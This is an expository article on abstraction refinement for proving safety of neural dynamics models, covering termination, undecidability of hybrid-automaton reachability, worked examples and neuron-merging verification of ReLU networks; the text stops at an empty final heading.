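# Termination and State Growth in Abstraction Refinement for Neural Dynamics Models

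## What does a refinement loop do, and what counts as finishing?

Abstraction refinement is a technique for proving that a system can never reach a dangerous state. A program builds a coarse, finite model of the system and searches it exhaustively for a path to such a state. If the path it finds is a false alarm, meaning the real system can't follow it, the program refines the part of the model that caused it and searches again. Engineers first used this loop on digital circuits and C programs, and later on machines whose positions and speeds vary continuously. On such machines the loop may never stop, and the finite model may grow too large to search. Both problems matter more now that engineers use neural networks to model how the machines move.

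A neural dynamics model is a trained network that gives the next state of a system:

$$x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, a list of real numbers such as positions, angles and speeds, and $N$ is the network. If time is continuous, the network gives the rate of change instead, $dx/dt = N(x)$, and the model is called a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. Roboticists use both forms. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) plan a robot's moves with a model that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and they use a learned neural ODE for manipulation tasks that lack an analytical model. Once a fixed controller picks the action from the state, the action is no longer a separate input, and the model reduces to the short formula above.

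### Safety, and why a coarse model can prove it

Let $S$ be the set of all states, $S_0$ the initial states and $B$ the bad states. The system is safe if no run that starts in $S_0$ ever enters $B$. The reachability question is whether any such run does. Simulation cannot prove that the system is safe, because it tests finitely many starting points for finitely many steps, while safety must hold for every starting point and for runs of any length.

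An abstraction divides the state space into finitely many cells and treats each cell as one abstract state, so the method reasons about regions instead of points. The original system, which usually has infinitely many states, is called the concrete system. The abstraction must have an arrow from cell P to cell Q whenever at least one concrete state in P has its next state in Q, and it may also have extra arrows. A cell is initial if it contains an initial state and bad if it contains a bad one.

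For a neural dynamics model, this means bounding where $N$ sends a whole cell. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a tutorial by Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), shows the usual method for dynamical systems in general, which is to enclose the image of the cell in a box, or more tightly in a polytope, and draw an arrow to every cell the enclosure touches. Its running example is a vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading. Dividing each of the three into ten intervals gives 1,000 abstract states.

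A proof on the abstraction also holds for the concrete system. Suppose a concrete run went from $S_0$ into $B$. Replacing each state on the run with the cell that contains it gives a path in the abstraction from an initial cell to a bad cell, because the abstraction has an arrow for every concrete step. If an exhaustive search finds no such path, then no concrete run of any length goes from $S_0$ into $B$.

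The reverse inference fails, because a path in the abstraction can enter a cell at one point and leave it from another. A network with a single ReLU neuron (a unit that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise) is enough to show it:

$$N(x) = 1.2 + 4\max(0,\; x - 1.5)$$

Suppose the states are the numbers $x \ge 0$, divided into three cells: the initial states $I = [0,1)$, the middle states $M = [1,2)$ and the bad states $U = [2,\infty)$. The network sends all of $I$ to 1.2, so the abstraction has an arrow from $I$ to $M$. It sends 1.9 to 2.8, so there is also an arrow from $M$ to $U$. The abstraction therefore contains the path $I, M, U$ into the bad cell, but every concrete run moves to 1.2 in one step and stays there. A path like this, which reaches a bad state in the abstraction but which no concrete run follows, is called a spurious counterexample.

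*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sound abstractions, whose guarantees carry over only from the abstraction to the concrete system, from complete ones, on which a controller meets a specification if and only if it meets it on the concrete system. Refinement exists because the abstractions that take little computation are sound but incomplete. A proof about a learned model also may not hold for the real system that the model was trained on, and Samari and colleagues describe the mismatch between the two as difficult to quantify.

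### The loop, step by step

In 2003 Clarke, Fehnker and colleagues, in *Abstraction and Counterexample-Guided Refinement in Model Checking of Hybrid Systems*, extended to continuous dynamics a loop that earlier work had developed for finite-state systems. Its name is counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, and it goes like this:

1. Build an initial abstraction. It should be coarse, but it must keep initial states and bad states in separate cells.
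2. Model check it, that is, search the finite graph exhaustively for a path from an initial cell to a bad cell. If there is none, stop and report that the system is safe.
3. Validate the path. Start with the concrete states in its first cell and compute all their successors. Keep those that lie in the second cell, compute the successors of those, and so on along the path. In symbols, $R_0 = S_0$ and $R_k = \mathrm{succ}(R_{k-1}) \cap C_k$, where $C_k$ is the $k$-th cell after the first. If the last of these sets contains a bad state, stop and report a real counterexample. If some $R_k$ comes out empty, the path is spurious.
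4. Refine, and go back to step 2.

A round is one pass from a counterexample to the next. Refinement has two operations. If only part of a cell is reachable along the counterexample path, the loop splits the cell into the reachable part and the rest, and deletes the arrow from the previous cell to the rest. If no part of the cell is reachable along the path, the loop deletes the arrow from the previous cell to that cell.

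The order of these operations matters, as the one-neuron network shows. Validation gives $R_1 = \{1.2\}$, and then $R_2$ is empty, since 1.2 maps to itself. Deleting the arrow from $M$ to $U$ now would be a mistake, because 1.9 does go to a bad state. So the loop first splits $M$ into $\{1.2\}$ and the rest of $M$, and then deletes only the arrow from $\{1.2\}$ to $U$. The next search finds a longer path, from $I$ to $\{1.2\}$ to the rest of $M$ to $U$. Validation fails at its second arrow, the loop deletes that arrow, and no path to $U$ is left. The loop has proved the network safe for all time in two rounds, using four abstract states.

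Clarke and colleagues prove that each refinement operation yields a model that allows every behavior of the concrete system and no behavior that the old abstraction ruled out. The same argument for carrying a proof over to the concrete system therefore applies after every round.

*Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) describes a different version of the loop, which groups states by a finite list of yes-or-no conditions. When a counterexample is spurious, the loop refines the grouping by adding the properties of the concrete states on the counterexample's path to the list.

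### A car, a road and a canal

Clarke and colleagues studied hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. A hybrid automaton has a finite set of modes, each with its own differential equation and an invariant (the region in which the system may remain in that mode). Each switch between modes has a guard (the region in which it may happen) and may reset some variables. One step of the corresponding transition system is continuous motion in one mode followed by one switch.

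Their worked example is a controller that keeps a car out of a canal. The car drives at constant speed 2. Its position $x$ is measured from the middle of the road, and its heading $\gamma$ is zero when it points along the road, so $dx/dt = -2\sin\gamma$. The road runs from $x=-1$ to $x=1$, with a border on each side, and the canal begins at $x=-2$. The car starts anywhere on the road with a heading of up to 45 degrees either way. When it strays onto the left border, the controller turns it right at a rate of $\pi/4$ while a timer counts up. Once the car is back on the road, the controller turns it left while the timer counts down twice as fast. When the timer reaches zero, the car points along the road. The controller does the same on the right border, with left and right swapped.

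The motion can be checked by hand. A car that enters the left border at the full 45 degrees follows a circular arc and gets $(8/\pi)(1-\cos 45^\circ) \approx 0.75$ past the edge of the road before it turns back, missing the canal by about 0.25. On its return it straightens out 0.75 inside the edge, well short of the other border. The loop has to establish these facts without being given the solution to the equations.

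The automaton has seven modes: go ahead, left border, right border, correct left, correct right, straight ahead and in canal. The initial abstraction has eight abstract states, one for each mode except the starting mode, which has two (one for the initial states and one for the rest). Its transitions are based only on the automaton's switches between modes, not on the differential equations.

The prototype has two methods for computing successors, and both can include states that no trajectory reaches. The first, which takes less computation, minimises the distance between the next cell and the trajectories leaving the current one. If the minimum is above zero, no trajectory reaches the next cell. Otherwise, the method returns the whole next cell. The second method encloses all the trajectories in polyhedra and intersects these with the next cell.

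The first counterexample goes from the start to the left border to the canal. The distance method gives no useful information about the arrow from the start to the left border, because some initial states are already at $x=-1$. The loop then uses polyhedra to find which part of the left border the car can enter from the start, and splits that part from the rest. The minimum distance from the reachable part to $x=-2$ is positive, so the loop deletes the arrow from that part to the canal. The other part keeps its arrow to the canal.

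In the second counterexample, the car goes from the start to the right border, then to the correcting mode after it, across the road to the unvisited part of the left border, and into the canal. The loop splits the right border and then the correcting mode. It finds that a car coming off the right border never crosses the road, so it deletes the arrow to the left border.

The last path runs from the start to the left border and the mode that corrects from the left, then through the unvisited parts of the right border, its correcting mode and the left border, and ends in the canal. It fails at the step to the unvisited part of the right border. The loop splits the mode that corrects from the left, shows that a car in the reachable part cannot take that step, and deletes the arrow. No path to the canal remains, and the abstraction has grown from eight states to twelve.

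The initial abstraction contained only two counterexamples without cycles, yet the loop had to remove three. Refinement had created the third. The abstraction has a cycle between the right border and its correcting mode, and the second round split both, which opened up a new path through their leftover halves. Clarke and colleagues avoid this by testing short fragments of a counterexample before the whole. The fragment from the right border through the correcting mode to the left border is already impossible. Refuting it leaves the right border unsplit, and every other remaining counterexample contains the same fragment. They timed three variants on a 1.4 GHz Pentium 4:

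| Variant | Counterexamples | Polyhedral computations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyhedra only | 3 | 5 | 185 s |
| Distance method first, then polyhedra | 3 | 3 | 69 s |
| Short fragments first, then whole paths | 2 | 1 | 20 s |

Almost all the saving comes from doing fewer polyhedral computations, and the last two variants ranked in the same order on a larger model of a cruise-control system. All three variants prove the same result, but the choice of which cells to split and how to compute successors changes how much computation the loop needs and, in harder cases, can change whether it finishes.

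### Four endings

In the car example the loop ended with a proof of safety. The proof is valid even though every successor set was an over-approximation, because a set that is too large can only make the loop keep arrows that a tighter set might have let it delete.

A refinement loop can also end with a real counterexample. If the successor sets are exact and the last one contains a bad state, some concrete run reaches a bad state. If the sets are over-approximations, a path that survives validation may still be spurious. Clarke and colleagues suggest retracing the surviving path with under-approximations, which contain only true successors. If the last of these sets is not empty, the counterexample is real. A simulation that happens to reach a bad state would also show that the danger is real.

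If both attempts fail, the loop has a counterexample that it can neither confirm nor refute. Clarke and colleagues argue that when the over-approximations are tight, a spurious path that resists refutation indicates that real runs pass very close to the bad states. They recommend redesigning the system to widen the margin rather than trusting it, which is sensible advice for someone who can change the controller. For a neural dynamics model, the counterpart would be retraining. Shen and Chou do penalize large reachable sets when training their networks, but retraining a model does not change the physical machine it describes.

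The loop may also run forever, with each round removing one counterexample and the next search finding another. Clarke and colleagues say they cannot guarantee termination, because the concrete system may have infinitely many states and there may be no finite abstraction that settles the question. Their example is a puzzle by Douglas Hofstadter about strings of the letters M, I and U. Starting from MI, one may append U to a string that ends in I, double whatever follows an initial M, replace III by U, or drop UU. The question is whether these rules can produce MU. According to Clarke and colleagues, the loop would never finish if it computed exact successor sets. It finishes after one refinement with a cruder rule, which records only that the number of I's modulo 3 either stays the same or doubles. That number starts at 1, so it can only be 1 or 2 modulo 3, while MU has no I's and is therefore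 unreachable. In this case, the loop failed to terminate because it computed successors too precisely.

Soundness and termination are separate properties of a refinement loop. Soundness means that the loop never gives a wrong answer. Termination means that it always gives some answer. A program that runs forever on every input is sound because it never answers, while one that immediately prints "safe" always terminates but can be wrong. The loop of Clarke and colleagues is sound when it reports safety, but it may not terminate. Soundness is easy to lose in practice. Peper and colleagues list typical mistakes of inexperienced model-builders, such as leaving out an arrow for a behaviour that can occur, or pruning awkward behaviours without a certificate that the pruning is harmless.

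Current tools for neural systems mostly ensure termination by allowing "don't know" as an answer. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, check an emergency-braking system in which a neural network acts as a surrogate for the camera. They divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and follow each for 11.9 seconds of driving. Each cell ends as verified, falsified or unresolved. The program first searches for failures by sampling simulations, and re-evaluates any unsafe trajectory in higher-precision arithmetic before accepting it as a failure. It then refines the remaining cells by splitting them, but only to a fixed depth, so the procedure always stops. On a grayscale version of the benchmark, an earlier verifier had left 3,868 cells unresolved. Akinwande and colleagues verified 6,536 cells,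 falsified 3,464 and left none unresolved. On a colour version with a different surrogate, 1,825 cells were still unresolved after 550 GPU-hours, but the procedure had not yet analysed 1,822 of them. The other three remained undecided after analysis.

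## Why can the loop run forever on a continuous or hybrid system?

The braking-system verifier always stops because it splits cells only to a fixed depth. Without such a limit, a refinement loop on a system with real-valued states can run forever for three reasons. Reachability may be undecidable for the class of systems the loop accepts, so no sound program can settle every case. A particular system may be safe but impossible to prove safe with a finite abstraction built from the kinds of cell the program can handle. Or such an abstraction may exist, but the loop keeps splitting cells in a way that never produces it.

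These situations look the same while the loop runs, because each produces one more spurious counterexample per round. A better splitting rule can fix the last problem, and a new cell shape can sometimes fix the middle one, but nothing can fix undecidability for a whole class of systems.

### No program can settle every case

Reachability for hybrid automata is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly and in finite time for every input. A refinement loop that always ended with a correct "safe" or "unsafe" would be such an algorithm. So every sound loop, meaning one whose "safe" and "unsafe" answers are always true, must run forever or give up on some hybrid automata.

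The undecidability proof uses clocks to simulate a two-counter machine, a simple program with two counters that hold whole numbers. The program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1, and branch on whether a counter is zero. No algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it eventually halts (Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook is the usual reference). In *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995) used this fact to look for the exact boundary between decidable and undecidable classes. The journal version (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) translates each two-counter machine into a hybrid automaton that can enter a particular mode if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm for reachability would therefore also solve the halting problem.

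All but one of the automaton's variables are clocks, which rise at rate 1. The exception, $z$, can rise at either of two rates, say 2 and 1. A clock reading of $2 \cdot (1/2)^u$ represents the counter value $u$, so 0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 1, 2 becomes 1/2, and so on. Subtracting 1 from the counter means doubling the clock's reading, and adding 1 means halving it. A hybrid automaton has no instruction for doubling, but it can get the same effect by timing its resets. Suppose a clock $c$ reads $x$, and a reference clock marks off periods of 4 time units:

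1. In the first period, $c$ reaches 4 after $4-x$ units. At that moment the automaton resets both $c$ and $z$ to 0.
2. For the remaining $x$ units, $c$ rises at rate 1 and $z$ at rate 2. At the end of the period $c$ reads $x$ again, and $z$ reads $2x$.
3. In the second period, $z$ rises at rate 1 and reaches 4 after $4-2x$ units. The automaton resets $c$ and $z$ again.
4. For the remaining $2x$ units, $c$ rises at rate 1 and ends at $2x$.

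To halve the reading, the automaton uses the rates in the opposite order. To test for zero, it checks whether $c$ is exactly 2.

The counters can grow without limit, but every variable in this automaton stays within the interval from 0 to 8. Henzinger and colleagues point out that the construction relies on the density of the real numbers, not their infinite extent, because it encodes a large counter value as a very small clock reading. Confining a system to a bounded region, as an engineer would for a robot arm, therefore does not make reachability decidable.

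Reachability is decidable for some rectangular automata and undecidable for others. In each mode of a rectangular automaton, the rate of each variable lies in a fixed interval. For example, the water in a tank might fall at anything between 2 and 4 cm per second. Conditions may compare a variable with a constant but not with another variable. The automaton is initialized if it resets a variable whenever that variable's rate interval changes. Henzinger and colleagues prove that reachability is decidable for initialized rectangular automata. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can solve it using memory polynomial in the automaton's size, though it may take a very long time.

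Slightly relaxing these conditions can make reachability undecidable. If one variable can switch between two rates without a reset, reachability is undecidable for any two different rational rates, even if every other variable is a clock. A single stopwatch, which either runs at rate 1 or stops, is therefore enough. Allowing comparisons between variables also makes reachability undecidable if one variable has a constant rate other than 1, but not if all the variables are clocks.

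### A longer search can find a violation but cannot confirm safety

Undecidability affects safe and unsafe systems differently. Suppose a program can compute exactly which states the system reaches in one step from a given set. Starting from the initial states, it computes the states reachable within one step, two steps and so on. If the system is unsafe, some run enters a bad state after a finite number of steps $k$, and the program finds it when it gets to $k$. If the system is safe, the program never finds a violation, but checking $k$ steps doesn't rule out a violation at step $k+1$. The program can then stop only if some step adds no new states, which may never happen.

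Henzinger and colleagues describe this search as a semi-decision procedure for reachability, meaning that it halts if the target is reachable but may run forever if it is not. It works on linear hybrid automata, in which linear inequalities define all the rates and conditions, because the successors of a region defined by linear inequalities can also be defined by linear inequalities. *Hybrid Automata*, by Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues, gives two semi-decision procedures for automata whose variables all change at constant rates, and notes that reachability is undecidable even for very restricted classes.

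No such procedure can exist for safety on the same class. If one did, a program could run it alongside the search for violations. Every system is either safe or unsafe, so one of the two would always halt, and the program would decide reachability, which is undecidable for this class.

A system with real-valued states has uncountably many runs, so the search cannot try them one at a time. *Hybrid Automata-based CEGAR for Rectangular Hybrid Systems* (Prabhakar, Duggirala and colleagues) instead uses a path through the modes of the abstraction as the counterexample. Each path stands for a possibly infinite set of runs, and a program can list the paths one after another. The paper's refinement loop terminates on every rectangular automaton that can reach its bad mode, but the paper does not guarantee termination for safe rectangular automata in general.

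The asymmetry also affects planning, where the aim is to find a plan that reaches the target. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that when a planner finds no plan for a hybrid system, nobody can tell whether the problem has no solution or the failure comes from undecidability.

All of this assumes exact successor sets. For most nonlinear dynamics, a program can compute only over-approximations, and with these the loop can fail to confirm a violation as well as safety.

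### Some safe systems have no finite proof

When a refinement loop reports that a system is safe, it has found an inductive invariant that proves safety. This invariant is the union of all the abstract states that the final abstraction can reach from its initial cells. It contains every initial state and no bad state, and every concrete step that starts inside it also ends inside it, because the abstraction has an arrow for every concrete step. Conversely, any such invariant gives a two-state abstraction, with the invariant as one cell, everything else as the other, and no arrow from the first to the second. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* accordingly describes refinement as a recipe for generating an invariant.

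Taken literally, this means that every safe system has a finite proof, since the set of reachable states is an inductive invariant. But a program has to write the invariant down and calculate with it, usually using intervals, boxes or polyhedra. So whether a finite proof exists depends on which cell shapes the program may use.

A rotation of the plane shows how much the shape matters. In *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*, Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019) consider the map

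$$x_{k+1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{bmatrix}1 & -2\\ 2 & 1\end{bmatrix}x_k, \qquad x_0 = (1,0)$$

which turns each point by about 63.4 degrees around the origin. The angle is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so the run never repeats, and its points come arbitrarily close to every point of the unit circle. Let the bad state be (3, 3). It lies more than 3 units from the circle, so the system is plainly safe. Fijalkow and colleagues nevertheless report that no finite union of polyhedra is an invariant here, except the whole plane.

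The reason, at least for unions that include their own edges, is that if such a set contains a point, it also contains every later point of that point's run, and therefore the whole circle through it. The set is then made up of complete circles around the origin. Unless it is the whole plane, it must have a curved edge, but a finite union of polyhedra has only straight edges. A loop that uses polygons as cells can therefore never report that this system is safe, however it splits them. If circles are allowed, two abstract states, the unit circle and the rest of the plane, are enough. Undecidability is not the cause of this failure, since an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether repeatedly applying a single matrix takes one given point to another.

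Bisimulation is the standard tool for deciding which states can be merged without changing whether a bad state is reachable. Two states are bisimilar if both are bad or neither is, and if each step from either one has a matching step from the other to a bisimilar state. If merging bisimilar states leaves finitely many classes, they form a finite abstraction without spurious counterexamples, and one exhaustive search settles the reachability question. Some families of systems have such an abstraction. *Discrete abstractions of hybrid systems* (Alur, Henzinger and colleagues, 2000) reduces several classes of hybrid systems to purely discrete ones that preserve the properties of interest. *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems* (2014) constructs a finite bisimulation for systems that switch between stable linear parts, within a bounded region of the state space.

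Merging often leaves infinitely many classes instead. Take the map $x \mapsto \min(2x, 1)$ on the interval $[0,1]$, with 1 as the bad state. States in $[1/2, 1)$ reach 1 in one step, states in $[1/4, 1/2)$ in two, states in $[1/8, 1/4)$ in three, and so on. States that take different numbers of steps to reach the bad state have different futures, so no two of these intervals can merge, and no finite abstraction of this system is exact. Having infinitely many bisimulation classes doesn't rule out a finite proof of safety, however, because such a proof doesn't need an exact abstraction. If the only initial state is 0, which the map sends to itself, the two cells $\{0\}$ and $(0,1]$ prove the system safe.

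Because reachability is undecidable for linear hybrid automata, some safe automata have no invariant made of finitely many polyhedra with rational coefficients. If every safe automaton had one, a program could list all the candidates and check each one using only linear arithmetic, while also searching longer and longer runs for a violation. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the program would decide reachability. The same argument applies to any family of cells that a program can list and check.

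No algorithm can always decide whether a safety proof exists. *The existence of polyhedral invariants is undecidable for linear systems* (Monniaux, 2026) shows this for programs that use only linear arithmetic and proofs that use one convex polyhedron per program location. For any counter machine, Monniaux constructs a program that is always safe but has such a proof if and only if the machine halts.

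The construction works because a parabola eventually rises above any straight line. Monniaux's program simulates the machine while tracking the elapsed time $t$ and the sum $1 + 2 + \dots + t = t(t+1)/2$. After each step, it copies both numbers and counts the copies back down. In an actual run, the copied sum ends at exactly 0, and the program enters the bad state only if the sum ends below 0.

If the machine halts, there are finitely many points to cover, and Monniaux builds a bounded polyhedron around them that is an invariant excluding the bad state. If the machine runs forever, some polyhedron must contain infinitely many points of the parabola. That polyhedron is convex and unbounded, so it contains an entire ray along which $t$ grows, and the ray eventually falls below the parabola. Counting down from a point below the parabola gives a negative sum and leads to the bad state, so the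 polyhedron is not an invariant that excludes it.

Fijalkow and colleagues prove a related result for finite unions of polyhedra, for programs that may apply either of two matrices at each step. The question stays undecidable even when the bad point keeps a positive distance from every reachable point. These results mean that, while a loop is still running, no general method can determine whether a polyhedral proof exists.

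### A finite proof may exist and the loop may still miss it

Monniaux notes that his problem is semi-decidable, because a program can list every candidate invariant and stop at the first that works. Listing every candidate is impractical for verifying a robot, so practical tools choose their next cells by heuristics. Monniaux observes that these heuristics may miss a suitable invariant even when one exists. A refinement loop uses the latest counterexample to choose its next cells, and it can run forever even on a system with a one-line proof.

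The map $x \mapsto x/2$ on $[0,1]$ is safe when runs start in $[1/2,1]$ and the only bad state is 0, because half of a positive number is positive. Suppose the first abstraction has three cells, the initial states $[1/2,1]$, the middle $(0,1/2)$ and the bad state $\{0\}$, with arrows from the initial cell to the middle, from the middle to itself, and from the middle to $\{0\}$. The last arrow is spurious. A program could easily add it by enclosing the image of the middle cell, $(0,1/4)$, in the closed interval $[0,1/4]$, which contains 0.

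Suppose the loop of Clarke and colleagues uses exact successor sets and validates whole counterexamples from the start. The first counterexample goes from the initial cell through the middle cell to $\{0\}$. The initial states can reach only the part $[1/4,1/2)$ of the middle cell, and none of those points maps to 0. So the loop splits the middle cell into $[1/4,1/2)$ and $(0,1/4)$, and deletes the arrow from $[1/4,1/2)$ to $\{0\}$. But $(0,1/4)$ keeps its arrow to $\{0\}$, and the next search finds a path through it.

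| Round | Cell the loop cuts off | Cell that keeps its arrow to $\{0\}$ | Abstract states afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $[1/4,\,1/2)$ | $(0,\,1/4)$ | 4 |
| 2 | $[1/8,\,1/4)$ | $(0,\,1/8)$ | 5 |
| 3 | $[1/16,\,1/8)$ | $(0,\,1/16)$ | 6 |
| $n$ | $[2^{-(n+1)},\,2^{-n})$ | $(0,\,2^{-(n+1)})$ | $n+3$ |

This continues forever because each round proves that runs do not reach 0 in $n+1$ steps but leaves a smaller interval next to 0 with the same spurious arrow.

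The loop terminates if it checks the one suspicious arrow, from the middle cell $(0,1/2)$ to $\{0\}$, on its own. The successors of the whole cell are $(0,1/4)$, which does not contain 0, so the loop can delete the arrow without any splitting. This leaves no path to the bad state, and the proof has three abstract states. Testing short fragments first in this way saved time on the car example of Clarke and colleagues, and on the halving map the loop does not terminate without it. Validation from the start proves a fact about only the states that runs have reached so far, but the safety proof needs a fact about the entire cell.

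The loop can run forever even when every run stays well away from the bad states. Extend the state space to $[-1,1]$, let the bad states be $[-1,-1/2]$, and make the middle cell $(-1/2, 1/2)$. Every run now stays more than 1/2 away from the bad states. If the initial abstraction has a spurious arrow from the middle cell to the bad cell, validation of whole counterexamples still cuts off $[1/4,1/2)$, then $[1/8,1/4)$, and so on. Initial abstractions often have such arrows, as the one for the car did.

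Testing single arrows doesn't solve the problem for every system, though. In the one-neuron network from the previous section, the arrow from the middle cell to the bad cell was real, so the loop had to split the middle cell first.

Divergence can happen even in classes for which reachability is decidable. Henzinger and colleagues give an example with two clocks, one of which resets to 0 each time it reaches 1 while the other keeps rising. A search that computes successor sets until nothing new appears never finishes, because the second clock always has a new value. They fix this by enlarging the successor sets, letting a variable that has passed every constant in the problem jump to any other value beyond those constants. The jump doesn't affect whether the automaton can reach the states in question, and with it the search finishes on every initialized rectangular automaton.

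The MU-puzzle from the previous section shows the same effect without continuous variables. The loop runs forever with exact successor sets but finishes with a cruder rule that tracks only the number of I's modulo 3. In the method of Clarke and colleagues, the first abstraction has two states, one for strings with remainder 1, including MI, and one for strings with remainder 0 or 2, including MU. The first counterexample is a single step from the first state to the second. It is spurious, because one step from MI gives only MIU or MII. Refining with the cruder rule separates remainder 2 from remainder 0. No arrow then leads from either of the other states to the one containing MU, which completes the proof with three abstract states.

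Exact successor sets depend on the details of individual strings, and the rules keep producing new strings forever. The cruder rule works because it keeps only the property of each string that the proof needs, but someone had to think of that property. Clarke and colleagues say that choosing the initial abstraction and the successor function may require a good deal of insight. For hybrid systems, they found heuristics that work well on their examples.

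### What undecidability does not show

Undecidability is a property of a class of systems. For any individual system, either a program that prints "safe" or one that prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The theorem rules out a single algorithm that is right about every system in the class. It also implies that a sound loop fails on infinitely many of them, since a programmer could handle a finite number of failures by storing the right answers in a table. It doesn't identify those systems or imply that they include the ones engineers care about.

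For example, the loop proved the car safe in Clarke and colleagues' steering controller model, even though the model is not an initialized rectangular automaton. Its timer changes rate without a reset, which that class does not allow, and the car's sideways speed depends on the sine of its heading, which takes the model even further from the class. Henzinger and colleagues likewise report that HyTech verified a communication protocol from Philips audio equipment, although the tool's search is not guaranteed to terminate on linear hybrid automata in general. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* also notes that refinement has given good results in practice despite the lack of any guarantee.

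A loop that fails to stop is not evidence that the problem is undecidable. The halving map and the rotation are both easy to settle by hand, yet refinement can run forever on the halving map because of how it splits cells, and on the rotation because of the shape of the cells. When a loop diverges in practice, it is therefore worth trying a different splitting rule, a different cell shape or a coarser successor function before concluding that the problem cannot be solved.

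Restricting the class of systems can make reachability decidable. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) note in *Inductive Reachability Witnesses* that refinement-based model checkers can guarantee an answer when every variable takes finitely many values, but not when variables are real numbers. The undecidability proof for hybrid automata relies on modes, clocks and resets, none of which appear in $x_{k+1} = N(x_k)$, so it does not by itself settle whether reachability is decidable for systems that consist only of a trained network.

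## Do trained neural networks escape the problem?

A trained network has a fixed number of neurons and no modes, clocks or resets. This guarantees that a refinement loop terminates if it only has to check one application of the network. The guarantee no longer holds when the network's output becomes its next input, as it does in a neural dynamics model.

### One application of a network

Refinement can operate on the network instead of the state space, as Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz showed in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019). They check whether any input in a given region makes the network's single output exceed a constant $c$. Their abstraction is a smaller network whose output is at least as large as the original's on every input. If the smaller network's output never exceeds $c$ in that region, neither does the original's.

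They shrink the network by merging neurons in the same layer. This is sound only for neurons that affect the output in the same way, so they first split each hidden neuron into at most four copies, sorted by the sign of their outgoing weights and by whether raising the neuron's value raises or lowers the output. The split network computes exactly the same function. When two neurons of the same kind both raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of their incoming weights and the sum of their outgoing weights. When both lower the output, it takes the smaller incoming weight instead.

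Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, give an example that is easy to check by hand:

$$N(x) = 3\max(0,\,10x) + 4\max(0,\,x)$$

No input between 20 and 21 produces an output above 800, because the largest output is $N(21) = 714$. Merging the two neurons gives $N'(x) = 7\max(0,\,10x)$, and $N'(20) = 1400$, so the verifier returns 20 as a counterexample. This counterexample is spurious, since $N(20) = 680$. The only possible refinement splits the merged neuron again, which restores the original network. The verifier then proves the claim on that network, having taken longer than it would have by checking it directly.

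Elboher and colleagues do all the merging before the first check, and after that the loop only splits neurons. Each split adds a neuron, so at worst the loop returns after finitely many splits to the original network, which has no spurious counterexamples. They tested the method on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden neurons, or 1,200 after the preparatory splitting, so no run can need more than 1,200 splits.

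The argument assumes that the verifier stops on every network it receives, which is possible for ReLU networks. Once a program has fixed which neurons are active (passing their input on) and which are inactive (returning zero), the network is an affine function. Finding an input with a forbidden output is then a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The set of inputs that share one such pattern is an activation region. A network with $n$ ReLU neurons has at most $2^n$ of these regions, so the verifier has finitely many cases to check even though there are infinitely many inputs.

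A network with 300 neurons can have up to $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, patterns of active and inactive neurons, so checking them all is infeasible even though the number is finite. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, prove that the one-application question is NP-complete, even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one quickly. Sälzer and Lange use the pattern of active and inactive neurons as the proposed solution. This repairs a gap in an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues, who used the bad input without showing that it has a short description.

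At first, abstraction reduced network size only modestly. In the runs of Elboher and colleagues that finished within 20 hours, the final network averaged 268.8 neurons, compared with 310 in the original (counting inputs and outputs). Merging as many neurons as possible at the start almost always took less time than merging fewer, although it may have needed more rounds. Later versions of the loop restore less of the original network. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, also replace some neurons with constants, and report that their tool runs 11.6 to 26.6 times faster than that of Elboher and colleagues.

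Cohen and colleagues adjust the bound to be proved along with the network. In their example, the merged network exceeds the original by at least $1400 - 714 = 686$ over the whole interval. To prove that the original never exceeds 800, it is therefore enough to prove that the merged network never exceeds $800 + 686 = 1486$. Its largest output is 1470, so the proof succeeds on one neuron without any refinement.

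### Feeding the output back in

Running a neural dynamics model for $k$ steps is the same as applying one network made of $k$ copies of $N$ in sequence. The loop of Elboher and colleagues therefore stops for any fixed $k$, because at worst it refines back to this network. Safety for all time covers every $k$, so there is no longest network at which the loop must stop.

The number of activation regions has no limit either. Take this network on the interval $[0,1]$:

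$$N(x) = 2x - 4\max(0,\; x - 1/2)$$

The network's graph rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so it has two straight pieces. Applying the network twice gives four pieces, and applying it $k$ times gives $2^k$. After 20 steps there are more than a million pieces, although the network has only one ReLU neuron.

Some of the diverging examples in the previous section are neural networks. The halving map $x/2$ is one output neuron with weight 1/2. The doubling map $\min(2x, 1)$ equals $1 - \max(0,\; 1 - 2x)$, which takes one ReLU neuron, and the rotation of the plane is a single linear layer. So a refinement loop can run forever on a neural dynamics model because of a poor splitting rule or cells of the wrong shape. The harder question is whether a better algorithm could decide reachability for all such models.

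### A ReLU network that runs a program

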